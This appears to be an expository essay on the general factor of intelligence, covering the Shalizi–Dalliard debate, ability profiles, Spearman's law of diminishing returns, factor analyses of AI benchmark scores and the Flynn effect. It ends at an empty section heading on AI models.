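A general factor could arise under any of the four theories, so finding one doesn't show which theory is correct. The statistician Cosma Shalizi made this argument in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). Positive correlations between tests guarantee a general factor, whatever caused them, and the factor is often large. When Shalizi generated random positive correlations among five imaginary tests, a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average.

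Shalizi also simulated Thomson's theory on a larger scale, with 11 tests and 2,766 independent abilities. Each test used up to 500 abilities from a shared pool and up to 500 of its own. In the first run, one factor accounted for 48% of the variance in the scores of 1,000 simulated people. The average over 1,000 runs was 29%. The scores from the first run also passed a standard statistical test for having only one factor. Shalizi acknowledges that this makes the simulation unrealistic, because scores from real intelligence batteries fail it.

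Shalizi also argued that the positive manifold is partly circular. Psychologists accept a new intelligence test only if it correlates with existing ones, so the accepted tests are bound to correlate.

Dalliard replies that psychologists have repeatedly tried and failed to build tests of unrelated abilities. Besides the Woodcock-Johnson battery, Dalliard cites the Cognitive Assessment System, whose designers rejected g and set out to measure four separate processes. Its general factor was statistically indistinguishable from the one in a later edition of the Woodcock-Johnson. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget devised tasks to study how children's thinking develops and had no interest in ranking children, but his tasks also share a strong general factor. Among 150 children, that factor was closely related to scores on a standard IQ test. This evidence convincingly answers the charge of circularity,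 although the Piaget sample included unusually many children with mild intellectual disabilities, which probably inflated the correlations.

Both theories can explain Johnson's result that g factors from different batteries agree closely. Thomson's theory predicts this agreement if the batteries are broad and draw on the same pool, because two tests from different batteries would then share about as many processes, on average, as two tests from the same battery. Dalliard believes that the agreement contradicts Thomson's theory because each battery should sample different abilities and so produce a different g, but this doesn't follow when the batteries share so many processes.

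Dalliard also cites evidence beyond correlations between tests. In a large British study, g at age 11 accounted for about 59% of the variance in mathematics exam results five years later, and about 18% in art and design. Scores on tests with higher g loadings also tend to be more heritable, meaning that genetic differences account for more of their variation. When people retake a battery of tests, their scores rise most on the tests with the lowest g loadings, as if practice improved specific skills but not g.

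These findings show that g matters, but they are weaker evidence that it is a single cause. An index can predict exam results very well without causing them. Shalizi points out that the sum of a person's height and the level of fat in their blood would be heritable too, because both parts are. The practice effect is more informative because it shows the effect of a change. It fits a common cause that practice does not affect, but it also fits Thomson's theory if practice improves only a few of the many processes behind g. If mutualism is right, the practice effect suggests that abilities strengthen one another only weakly or slowly, at least in people old enough to take these tests.

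Finally, Dalliard argues that even if Thomson was right, people would still differ along an important general dimension. Shalizi accepts that IQ may help to predict grades or salaries, and that a single cause is possible. But he considers the usual evidence for a single cause irrelevant, and thinks the idea of one fits badly with what is known about the brain and the mind. Dalliard makes a good case that the general factor is a stable and useful fact about people, and Shalizi is right that factor analysis cannot establish what causes it.

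### What a profile adds

In older research, g accounted for 80 to 90% of the variance in school achievement that tests could predict. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* (Coyle, 2018) argues that specific abilities matter more than this suggests. In a representative sample of young Americans, the part of college admission scores that was unrelated to g predicted first-year college grades almost as well as g did. *How Specific Abilities Might Throw 'g' a Curve* (Ziegler and Peikert, 2018) found that tests of specific abilities predicted grades in mathematics, German and English slightly better than g when the model allowed a curved relation between ability and grades.

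Much of the recent research concerns ability tilt, the difference between a person's scores on two abilities. Someone who scores 700 in mathematics and 500 in verbal reasoning has the same total as someone who scores 600 in both, but has a mathematical tilt of 200 points.

Tilt helps little in predicting how well people do a given job. Kato and Scherbaum studied 23,994 workers in 80 jobs and compared each worker's tilt with the abilities the job required. Tilt was related to job performance in the expected direction in 27 of 36 comparisons, but adding tilt to g raised the accuracy of prediction by an average of only 0.007.

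It is much better at predicting the field in which people succeed. The best evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth. In *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, Park (2007) followed up 2,409 participants who had scored in the top 1% for their age. They had taken the SAT, a college admission test, before they were 13, because tests designed for their age would have been too easy to distinguish between them. Park compared their achievements about 25 years later in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) with those in the humanities.

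| Achievement | Difference in tilt between the STEM and humanities groups, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Bachelor's or master's degree | 0.71 |
| Doctorate | 0.63 |
| Tenure-track university post | 1.62 |
| Patent (STEM) or literary publication (humanities) | 1.67 |

The groups' total scores did not differ significantly in any row. Those who later obtained patents had averaged 626 in mathematics and 471 in verbal reasoning, a total of 1,097. Those who published novels and other literary works had averaged 561 and 567, a total of 1,128. A single score would have put the writers slightly ahead and would not have helped predict who would become an inventor.

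People who earned doctorates or university posts had also scored higher overall than the other participants, by between 0.68 and 1.09 standard deviations. Total ability therefore helped to predict how much these children would achieve, and tilt helped to predict in which field. However, some of the groups were small, and only 34 participants earned doctorates in the humanities.

Adding spatial ability improved the predictions further. *Creativity and Technical Innovation* analysed the 563 participants whose spatial ability Stanley had tested. Their mathematical and verbal scores accounted for 10.8% of the variance in whether they later obtained patents or published in various fields, and their spatial scores accounted for another 7.6%.

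Selecting only gifted children may have made tilt look more important in this study, but tilt also predicts college subjects and occupations in Coyle's representative American sample. The causes of tilt are less clear. A child who enjoys mathematics may practise it more, and the same interest may later lead to a career in engineering.

Coyle interprets tilt as a sign of a trade-off, in which time spent on mathematics leaves less time to develop verbal skills. Much of the evidence for this is a correlation between mathematical tilt and lower verbal ability once g is removed. As with the decathletes, removing overall ability can create this pattern by itself, even if learning one subject doesn't interfere with learning the other.

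### Whether abilities separate at high levels of g

A profile would be especially useful for able people if their abilities were less closely related than other people's. Spearman found that tests correlated less strongly among typical children than among children with special educational needs. Psychologists call this pattern Spearman's law of diminishing returns. One explanation, from process overlap theory, is that weak executive processes limit performance on nearly every test, but once they are strong enough, more specific abilities determine the result.

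*Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* reports on 10,535 Irish schoolchildren, divided into high and low scorers on a verbal reasoning test. On seven other tests, the first principal component accounted for 43.6% of the variance among the low scorers and 36.2% among the high scorers. Range restriction is unlikely to explain the difference, because splitting a symmetrical distribution in the middle narrows both halves equally.

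Blum and Holling's review of a century of research also found weaker correlations at higher levels of ability. In the American children that Bardach and colleagues studied, 26 of 34 estimates were in the same direction, though the effects were small. But *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* (Arden and Plomin, 2007) found mostly non-significant differences between ability levels in British twins aged seven to ten.

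An effect this small could come from the tests themselves. If a test has too many easy questions, able people's scores bunch together and correlate less with their scores on other tests. *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* (Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues, 2021) simulated tests with this fault and, separately, a sample with too many able people. Neither simulation included a real change in how abilities were related, but a standard method could not clearly distinguish either from a simulation that did.

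Illness and low motivation could have a similar effect. Someone who is ill or unmotivated on the day of testing will probably do badly on every test, which makes scores at the bottom of the range rise and fall together. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, showed by simulation that this alone can make g look stronger among low scorers.

Diminishing returns may therefore be real, but it is unclear from the evidence how much of the effect comes from the structure of people's abilities. Even taken at face value, the Irish results show only a modest change. The first component still accounted for more than a third of the variance among the high scorers, so a single score remained a useful summary of their abilities, though a somewhat poorer one.

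## What AI benchmark scores show when models are compared

Since 2023, researchers have analysed AI benchmark scores in the same way as human test scores, with each model in place of a person and each benchmark in place of a test. Nearly all the correlations they have found between benchmarks are positive, and the average is usually higher than the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of human mental tests. But AI models differ in ways that people do not, and these differences could produce the correlations even if the benchmarks measure no shared ability. Some models are a thousand times larger than others, some are years newer, and many are slightly altered copies of the same original.

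### From three factors to one

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) made the first attempt in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They analysed 29 large language models (AI models trained to predict text) on 27 tasks from a public collection called HELM. Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.56. A factor analysis produced three factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). Together they accounted for about 82% of the variance. The three-factor model fit the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where even a lenient standard requires 0.90. Burnell and colleagues expected a poor fit with so few language models, and a Bayesian analysis, which copes better with small samples, also found three factors.

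In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed a larger sample. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports that they began with 3,862 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download, and discarded near-copies, leaving 591. They expected separate factors like those in the CHC model of human abilities, such as reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but no statistical model of that kind fitted acceptably. A model with one general factor and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge did fit. The general factor loaded on all 12 benchmarks, at 0.81 on average, and accounted for 66% of the variance. Kearns also describes a 2024 study by Ruan and colleagues in which the first principal component captured about 80% of the variance in 77 models' scores on seven benchmarks.

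Later studies had similar results. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found one factor that explained 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. They chose one factor by parallel analysis, which keeps only the factors that are larger than those in random data of the same size. Krakauer found a first component that explained 90% of the variance, but only 19 models had scores on all five benchmarks. Kearns had the largest sample, with 4,395 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, and used 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of problems on which earlier models had scored below the average person. The first component accounted for 62% of the variance.

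*AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested whether creativity has a general factor too. It collected 67 text datasets from published research and sorted them into brainstorming, problem solving, science and technology, storytelling, figurative language and humour. Across 83 models, a single factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance in the six domain averages. The top model still varied by domain, and Kimi K2.5 came first in problem solving but did not reach the top five in any other domain.

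The creativity factor overlaps heavily with general capability. Models' overall creativity scores had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of ordinary benchmarks. Beaty and colleagues argue that the two are separable, because the factor still captured 77% of the variance after they removed what a test of abstract reasoning could predict. But a single test measures general capability imperfectly, so much of the influence of general capability remains in the scores after this adjustment.

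To make the studies comparable, the table gives the average correlation and the first factor's share for each. Where a study reports only one of these, the other is estimated by assuming that all the tests correlate equally.

| Study | Models | Tests | First factor or component | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | about 58% | 0.56 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | 0.73 |
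| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | 80% | about 0.77 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 62% | 0.64 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 0.82 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | about 0.75 |
| Beaty and colleagues | 83 | 6 domain averages | 81.5% | about 0.78 |

Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs instead of extracting a factor. Among 15 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI takes this as a sign of a common factor behind AI capabilities. The individual correlations are imprecise because some pairs had only five models in common. With five models, only a perfect match between the two rankings would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The medians are more reliable because they draw on many pairs.

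### Why studies find different numbers of factors

The three factors found in the 2023 data fit a hierarchy with one general factor above them, like the one that psychologists use for human abilities. The 27 tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, so the first principal component must account for at least 58% of the variance. Burnell and colleagues used a method that spreads this shared variance over several correlated factors. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling, while reasoning and language modelling correlated at 0.22. A general factor would reproduce these correlations exactly if it loaded at about 1.00 on comprehension, 0.51 on reasoning and 0.43 on language modelling.

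The results also depend on which tasks are included. The language modelling factor rested mainly on four tests of how well a model predicts or judges ordinary text, and most later studies left out tests of this kind. Developers often give a model further training to follow instructions, which makes it more useful but moves it away from predicting text. In the 2023 sample, models with this training tended to reason better (a correlation of 0.44) and to do worse at language modelling (−0.50). Tests that left out language modelling could not have shown this difference.

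Averaging tests before the analysis pushes the result towards one factor. Beaty and colleagues averaged about 11 datasets for each domain, which cancels out much of what is peculiar to any one dataset. If every pair of datasets correlates at r, two averages of m datasets each correlate at

mr / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Because each average combines 11 datasets, the averages would correlate at 0.78, the figure in the table, even if individual datasets correlated at only 0.24. With that lower correlation, the first component of 67 separate datasets would capture 25% of the variance rather than 81.5%. The real correlations may be higher, especially if datasets within a domain resemble one another more than datasets in different domains. But a smaller comparison in the same study suggests that single creative tasks are only loosely related. On five tasks that both models and people completed, the reported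 consistency of the scores implies an average correlation between tasks of about 0.26 for models and 0.13 for people.

The scale of the scores can change how much of the variance one factor explains. When Kearns analysed raw percentages, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the 19 tasks shared. When Kearns transformed the same scores to allow for guessing and to stretch out those near the top and bottom of the range, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%.

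In a version of the analysis that also included model size, Kearns interprets three similar factors as different capabilities. One covers simple tasks such as counting objects, another covers tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third covers tasks that require keeping track of many steps. Scores on these factors start to rise at successively larger model sizes, so the factors may partly separate easy tasks from hard ones rather than different kinds of ability.

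The same doubt applies to a pattern that Krakauer found after removing the general factor from the five benchmarks. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. As with the decathletes, this is mostly a result of the calculation, because five equally correlated tests would leave an average of −0.25. The departures from that average are more informative. School arithmetic and short programming problems still correlated at 0.53, and competition mathematics and graduate-level science at 0.59, while school arithmetic and graduate-level science correlated at −0.80. Krakauer calls the two clusters "execution" and "reasoning", but the execution tests are also much easier than the reasoning tests.

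### Claudiness

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes what remains in the scores behind the ECI after the general component is removed. The analysis covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance and had only positive weights. Many scores were missing, so the analysis estimated them from the five most similar models. This probably strengthened the common pattern, since models that scored alike on some tests were given similar scores on the tests they were missing.

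The second component was of borderline statistical significance in a parallel analysis. Its largest positive weights were on four agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out a long task that takes many steps, such as doing office work on a computer or building a factory in a video game. Its largest negative weights were on two tests of understanding images or video and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A colleague of the analyst immediately recognised the pattern as "Claude", Anthropic's family of models. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

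As in the decathlon data, any component after the first has to contrast some tests with others. The "Claudiness" component shows that these Claude models did better on agentic tasks, and worse on vision and advanced mathematics, than other models of the same general level. A high score does not show that a model is bad at mathematics in absolute terms, or that training on agentic tasks made it worse at mathematics.

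Five models from one developer would rarely end up at the top by chance, but they are not five independent pieces of evidence, because successive models from one company have much in common. Epoch AI points out that the pattern matches Anthropic's known focus on agentic coding. The models at the two extremes date from 2024 and 2025, and the pattern may change as developers' priorities change. It limited the single score's usefulness for choosing between models from that period, because two models with the same ECI could differ noticeably in how well they operated a computer.

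### How much model size and release date explain

An AI model's size is the number of parameters it has, which are the values that training adjusts. Larger models tend to do better on most tasks, so size alone could make benchmark scores rise and fall together. Suppose that size predicts a share q of the variance in each of two tests that correlate at r. The partial correlation between the tests, with size held constant, is then

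(r − q) / (1 − q)

Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve to scores against model size for each of the 19 tasks, then correlated the curves' errors between tasks. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. By the formula, size would have to predict about 31% of the variance in each task to cause this fall, which is within the 12% to 52% that the curves predicted. To remove the correlation entirely, size would have to predict 64% of the variance in a typical task, more than it did in any of the 19.

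Kearns then built a model to separate size from capability. Psychologists' factor models estimate capabilities from test scores and ignore size, which has no equivalent in people. Scaling laws, which AI developers use to forecast performance, predict scores from size or computing power but make no allowance for the peculiarities of each test. The combined model has two steps:

capability = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder

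score = loading × capability + error specific to the test

The rest reflects differences between models of the same size, which may come from better data or training methods. The actual statistical model has five capabilities, each with its own weight for size, and every test score can depend on all five.

With this model, the factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, whereas one dominant factor had accounted for 72% in the raw scores. Kearns concludes that the general factor was mostly a stand-in for size, and calls it "illusory". The results do not support so strong a conclusion. The combined model also used the transformed scores, and the transformation alone had already produced almost the same split without any information about size. Size also predicted only 47% of the variance in the dominant factor of the raw scores, and only 25% of the variance in the general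 factor in Ilić and Gignac's sample.

A prediction test in the same study is also evidence that the general factor is not only size. Kearns withheld each task in turn and predicted the scores of the models that did best on it. Predictions from size alone had an average squared error of 3.56. Predictions from principal components of the other 18 tasks had an error of 1.47, and those from the combined model had an error of 1.16. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Results on other tasks therefore provide much information about a model that its size does not.

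The number of parameters is a crude measure of scale because some models use only a fraction of their parameters to produce each word. Among the creativity study's 42 models with published sizes, creativity had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the total number of parameters but only 0.37 with the number used for each word. The computing power used in training might explain more of the general factor than either count does.

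It is also debatable whether an analysis should control for size. If larger models are better at everything because size improves some shared ability, controlling for size removes part of that ability from the comparison. Similarly, good nutrition might make some athletes better at all ten decathlon events, and their general advantage would still be real even though its cause was known. Controlling for size can help identify what else makes models differ, but it cannot show that the part it removes was spurious.

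Release date raises a similar problem, because developers keep improving their models. In Krakauer's data, a straight-line trend over time accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each of the five benchmarks. After Krakauer subtracted the trend, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation was still 0.71. A model that was better than expected for its date on one benchmark was usually better than expected on the others. With 19 models these figures are rough, and subtracting the date also removes some of the effect of computing power, which grew over the same years. (How the factor changes from one period to the next is a separate question.)

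Epoch AI's examples show how much the range of release dates can affect the agreement between benchmarks. METR's time horizon results cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, includes only models released since December 2024. Epoch AI warns that over such a short period, benchmarks may well rank models differently. The median correlations of 0.68 and 0.79 are not adjusted for release date, so they probably overstate how closely benchmark scores correlate among the models a customer might choose between today.

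### Similar models, similar tests and shared data

Near-copies make a sample look larger than it is. Of the 29 models in the 2023 study, 21 came from three companies, and many were the same design in different sizes. The 4,395 models that Kearns analysed represent only 64 architectures, or basic designs. If hundreds of people upload slightly modified versions of one strong model, that model's strengths and weaknesses count hundreds of times. Ilić and Gignac's general factor remained after near-copies were removed, so copying is unlikely to be the main cause of the pattern. But significance tests on the full leaderboard treat each model as independent, so they greatly overstate the strength of the evidence.

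Overlap between benchmarks also inflates correlations. In the BIG-Bench Hard results, two tasks that involve recalling the properties of listed objects correlated at 0.93, while a task about sports knowledge and a logic puzzle about who is lying correlated at only 0.11. All 19 tasks were multiple choice, so skill at that format may explain some of the correlation between them. But similar content cannot explain most of the correlation in Epoch AI's comparison, where benchmarks from different categories correlated almost as strongly as those from the same category.

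Another possible cause is training data. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which Krakauer suggests could make their scores correlate without any shared mechanism of reasoning. Differences in the amount or quality of data could explain why some models do better than others, which data shared equally by every model could not, since a better collection is likely to contain more mathematics, computer code and factual knowledge at once. Leaked test questions could have a similar effect if some developers were less careful than others about keeping several benchmarks out of their training data.

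### Deep and contingent explanations

The remaining explanation is that developers deliberately improve everything at once. Epoch AI contrasts two imaginary worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it gets a model that is better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities and each takes separate work to improve, but developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

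Benchmark scores look much the same whether models have one general ability or many separate abilities that developers improve together. Suppose abilities are completely separate, but some developers have more money, staff and computing power than others and spread these evenly over every ability. If differences in resources account for 70% of the variance in each ability, every pair of abilities will correlate at 0.7. Factor analysis cannot distinguish this from a single ability that accounts for 70% of the variance in every test.

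The history of AI includes examples of both. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, was better than any human player but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then outperformed specialised programs on many language tasks. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries. Even that is not decisive, since the material might also improve performance in other fields.

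The proposed test is to find an unusual benchmark, one that developers have not trained for and whose questions have not leaked, and check whether scores on it correlate with the general component. In the deep world they should, but in the contingent world they should not, because nobody has worked to improve the ability the benchmark tests. This test is hard to carry out because outsiders do not know what a model saw in training, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual for it. Benchmarks on which the leading models do badly also attract more attention, so the well-known "unusual" tests are not a fair sample.

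Some existing results come close to this test. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three neuropsychological tests, which measure the ability to reason abstractly, keep track of where objects are hidden, and notice when a rule has changed. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on 11 standard benchmarks, as the deep explanation predicts. But scores on an image version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. With ten models, the 95% interval for that correlation is about −0.57 to 0.68, so the result is compatible with either explanation.

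The creativity results slightly support the deep explanation. Models that did well on the 67 datasets also tended to do well on standard benchmarks, and developers are unlikely to have trained specifically for all 67, many of which come from little-known papers. However, the datasets were public, and writing stories and inventing product ideas are ordinary uses of a chatbot, so developers have good reason to improve them. Neither result measures how far an ability extends to a task known to be new to the model.

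The answer affects what to expect from further spending. In the deep world, work on one valuable skill would also improve skills nobody had funded. In the contingent world, all capabilities could still improve, but only while developers had the money to work on each one. A general score would summarise past models equally well in both worlds, but in the contingent world it would be a less reliable guide to a model's performance on a neglected task.

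### Achievement, intelligence or generality

Some researchers accept the correlations but object to calling the common factor intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal. A proper test should therefore use tasks that the test-taker has never practised and ideally does not know about in advance. In 2024 they argued that developers' training and testing methods could be expected to produce artificial achievement or expertise rather than intelligence, because models learn from huge amounts of material similar to the tests. Ilić and Gignac took the same view of their general factor. Krakauer reports that they compared it to crystallized ability, the use of acquired knowledge, and found little evidence of fluid reasoning.

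In the creativity study, Beaty and colleagues gave models letter-string puzzles with a scrambled alphabet. A model has to find a rule, such as replacing the last letter with its successor, and apply it to the unfamiliar alphabet, so remembered answers help little. Across 82 models, success on these puzzles had a rank correlation of 0.55 with overall creativity scores, close to the 0.62 between creativity and a test of general knowledge. The models' shared advantage therefore does not come only from stored facts. However, the puzzles follow a familiar format, so they do not fully meet Gignac and Szodorai's standard of novelty.

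In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that AI evaluation should drop the idea of intelligence. They imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains the robot for the best average result across all three sports and succeeds. The second trains it only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and also fails, because each sport requires adjustments that conflict with the others. Dhar and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure generality, meaning expected performance across a range of tasks, without assuming that one trait produces it.

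The athletic quotient story assumes that the sports conflict, so it cannot show that real tasks do. Benchmark scores correlate positively, which gives no sign of such a conflict. But the conclusion does not depend on the story, because an average over many tasks can be useful whatever causes the scores, though someone would still have to choose the tasks and their weights.

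## What happens to a general factor over time

A general factor describes how people or AI models differ at the time of testing. The intelligence researcher James Flynn argued that it provides little information about how their abilities will change, and used the decathlon to explain why.

### Flynn's decathlon

Flynn argues in *Beyond the Flynn Effect* that a factor analysis of decathlon results from any one year would find an athletic g, because good athletes tend to beat average ones in every event. The 100 metres would load heavily on it and the 1500 metres much less. Walker and Caddigan's analysis of American college decathletes shows the same pattern.

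Flynn then imagines a country that becomes obsessed with the 100 metres, so its young people train for it. Over 30 years the average result improves by a full standard deviation in the 100 metres, by half a standard deviation in the hurdles and not at all in the high jump. All three events had large and similar loadings, so anyone forecasting from the loadings would have expected them to improve together. Yet a new factor analysis finds the same athletic g, because the better athletes still beat the average in every event by about the same margin.

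Flynn calls two skills functionally related if improving one improves the other. Sprinting and high jumping can correlate in every generation without being functionally related, because the same people are good at both. High jumpers who run at full speed mistime the jump and cannot turn their forward motion into lift. Speed also helps hurdlers only up to a point, because they must take the same number of steps between hurdles.

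### Uneven gains in IQ

Flynn devised the example to explain a puzzle in IQ scores, which rose through most of the twentieth century. Researchers call this rise the Flynn effect. One way to measure it is to give children an old edition of a test and a newer one standardised on a more recent sample. If they average 100 on the new edition and 108 on the old one, the population gained about 8 points between the two standardisations.

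The table gives Flynn's estimates for American children on the ten subtests of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children between 1947 and 2002. Each subtest is on the IQ scale, where 15 points is one standard deviation.

| Subtest | Task | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Answer general knowledge questions | 2.2 |
| Arithmetic | Solve number problems | 2.3 |
| Vocabulary | Define words | 4.4 |
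| Comprehension | Explain everyday situations | 11.0 |
| Picture Completion | Find what is missing from a picture | 11.7 |
| Block Design | Copy a pattern with blocks | 15.9 |
| Object Assembly | Put together a cut-up object | 17.4 (partly estimated) |
| Coding | Match symbols to a key at speed | 18.0 |
| Picture Arrangement | Order pictures to tell a story | 21.5 (partly estimated) |
| Similarities | Say what two things have in common | 23.9 |

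Similarities and Information have similar loadings on g, but the gain on Similarities was 11 times as large. In *Solving the IQ Puzzle*, Flynn attributes the difference to the spread of scientific ways of thinking. His example is the question of how dogs and rabbits are alike. A boy in 1900 would have answered that dogs are useful for hunting rabbits, which scores nothing, while a boy in 2007 would say that both are mammals, which earns full marks. The new habit of classifying things did much less to improve children's everyday vocabulary or factual knowledge.

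The composite score does not show any of this. Full-scale IQ rose by 17.6 points, more than the average gain of 12.8 points on the ten subtests. Few people are well above average on every subtest, so a child who gains a little on all of them moves up further in the ranking of total scores than in the ranking on a typical subtest. (The two figures are consistent with an average correlation between subtests of about 0.48, which is normal for mental tests.) If the 2002 average is set at 100, the children's grandparents' generation averaged 82 at the same age, and about a fifth of them would have scored 70 or below, low enough to suggest an intellectual disability. Flynn considers that implication absurd. The subtests suggest that the grandparents knew nearly as many words and facts, and did arithmetic nearly as well, but had less practice with abstract problems.

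Other studies have also found that score gains are not consistently larger on subtests with higher g loadings. *Is the Flynn effect on g?*, a meta-analysis with a total sample of 16,663, found a correlation of −0.38 between a subtest's g loading and its gain, so scores tended to rise less on the subtests most closely tied to g.

The size of the unevenness is less certain. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, analysed tests taken by 1,187 children in Louisville, Kentucky, between 1957 and 1999. Non-verbal scores had risen more than verbal ones when they compared editions of the test, as Flynn had done, but verbal scores had risen modestly more when they compared children born earlier with children born later. Under either method, the gains varied between subtests in ways that g loadings did not predict.

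### Gottfredson's objections

In 2007 the online magazine Cato Unbound published Flynn's essay *Shattering Intelligence* with a reply by Linda Gottfredson, a professor of education who defends g. In the reply, *Shattering Logic to Explain the Flynn Effect*, she accused Flynn of three fallacies.

One objection was that Flynn had confused averages with correlations. If everyone gained ten pounds, taller people would still tend to weigh more, and the correlation between height and weight would not change. Higher averages on Similarities therefore do not show that g has broken apart. The objection is correct and counts against the title of Flynn's essay, but the decathlon example already assumes it. Flynn's reply, *Measuring Two Different Things* (2007), treats comparing people and comparing generations as separate kinds of measurement.

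Gottfredson also objected that an IQ only ranks people against others of their age, while the raw number of correct answers has no meaning by itself, so nobody can tell whether the extra correct answers reflect more g or something narrower. She hoped that reaction times, which have a true zero, might eventually provide an absolute measure. Flynn replied, in the exchange collected in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, that some subtests already come close to an absolute scale. For example, a vocabulary of only 500 words was too small for reading a serious novel in 1900 and still is today.

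That works for vocabulary but less well for Similarities, because the boy in 1900 may have known that dogs and rabbits are both mammals but thought it too trivial to mention. Reaction times would not solve the problem either, because time having a zero point does not give intelligence one, and halving a reaction time need not mean doubling an ability.

The last objection was that a test's content is a poor guide to what it measures. Gottfredson argued that two tests with similar g loadings will predict achievement about equally well, however different their questions look. Even if this were true of people tested in the same year, it would not explain why scores on two such tests can diverge by more than 20 points over two generations.

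Gottfredson concedes the fact that matters most for Flynn's case, which is that the subtests with the highest g loadings did not gain the most, as they should have if g had risen. Gottfredson suggests that a narrower factor may have risen instead. Flynn replies that the gains do not follow the verbal, spatial or memory factors either. They end up agreeing that the same g appears in each generation and that a rise in g does not account for the pattern of gains, but they still disagree about whether g helps explain the history of test scores.

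Flynn goes too far when he says that American schools are wasting their time by teaching children puzzles like those in Raven's Progressive Matrices to improve their mathematics. His evidence is that scores on Raven's rose by about 27.5 points while Arithmetic scores barely moved. But other changes, such as worse mathematics teaching, could have cancelled out a benefit from practice with abstract puzzles. The trend shows that one skill can improve without the other, but it would take an experiment that trains one and measures the other to show that they are unrelated.

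### How the same factor survives uneven gains

A simple factor model separates what Flynn and Gottfredson were arguing about:

score on a test = average for that test + (loading × g) + part specific to the test

Correlations depend only on how people differ from the average. Adding 24 points to everyone's Similarities score and 2 points to everyone's Information score raises both averages but doesn't change the correlations, the loadings or the factor's share of the variance.

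If a rise in g were the only cause of the gains, each test's gain would equal the rise in g multiplied by the test's loading. If Similarities and Information both had loadings of 0.75, the gain of 1.6 standard deviations on Similarities would require g to rise by 2.1. That rise would also have lifted Information by 1.6, but Information rose by only 0.14.

This is a failure of measurement invariance, the condition that a test measures the same thing in the same way in two groups. If it held between generations, a parent and a child with equal underlying abilities would have the same expected score on every subtest. Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, compared generations of test-takers on five intelligence tests, including Dutch adults tested in 1967 and 1999, and concluded that invariance did not hold. Only some subtests were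 biased, but that is enough to make generational differences in total scores hard to interpret.

The factor stays exactly the same only if everyone gains equally. If gains differ between people, with a standard deviation of s, and are unrelated to their earlier scores, the correlation with a test that has not changed becomes

r′ = r / √(1 + s²)

Suppose half the athletes in Flynn's country take up sprinting seriously and gain two standard deviations, while the other half gain nothing. The average gain is still one standard deviation, but s is now 1, and a correlation of 0.5 between the sprint and the high jump falls to 0.35. A general factor therefore weakens when some people specialise, but not when everyone makes the same change.

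An Austrian study, *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024), looked for this weakening by comparing 1,392 people who took the same test in 2005, 2011 or 2018. Scores rose on all six subtests, most for number series and least for verbal comprehension. A measure of how well one factor explained the scores fell from 0.908 to 0.901 and then to 0.892, a change small enough to be due to chance. Much as in Flynn's example, scores rose unevenly while the factor hardly changed.

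A stable factor doesn't show that g has risen, although some researchers have interpreted it that way. Giangrande and colleagues point out that the strength of the correlations also depends on the loadings and on the variation specific to each test. Past gains also don't guarantee future ones. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* notes that scores have recently stalled or fallen in several countries, including Denmark, Finland and the Netherlands.

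### The rise and fall of G in AI models

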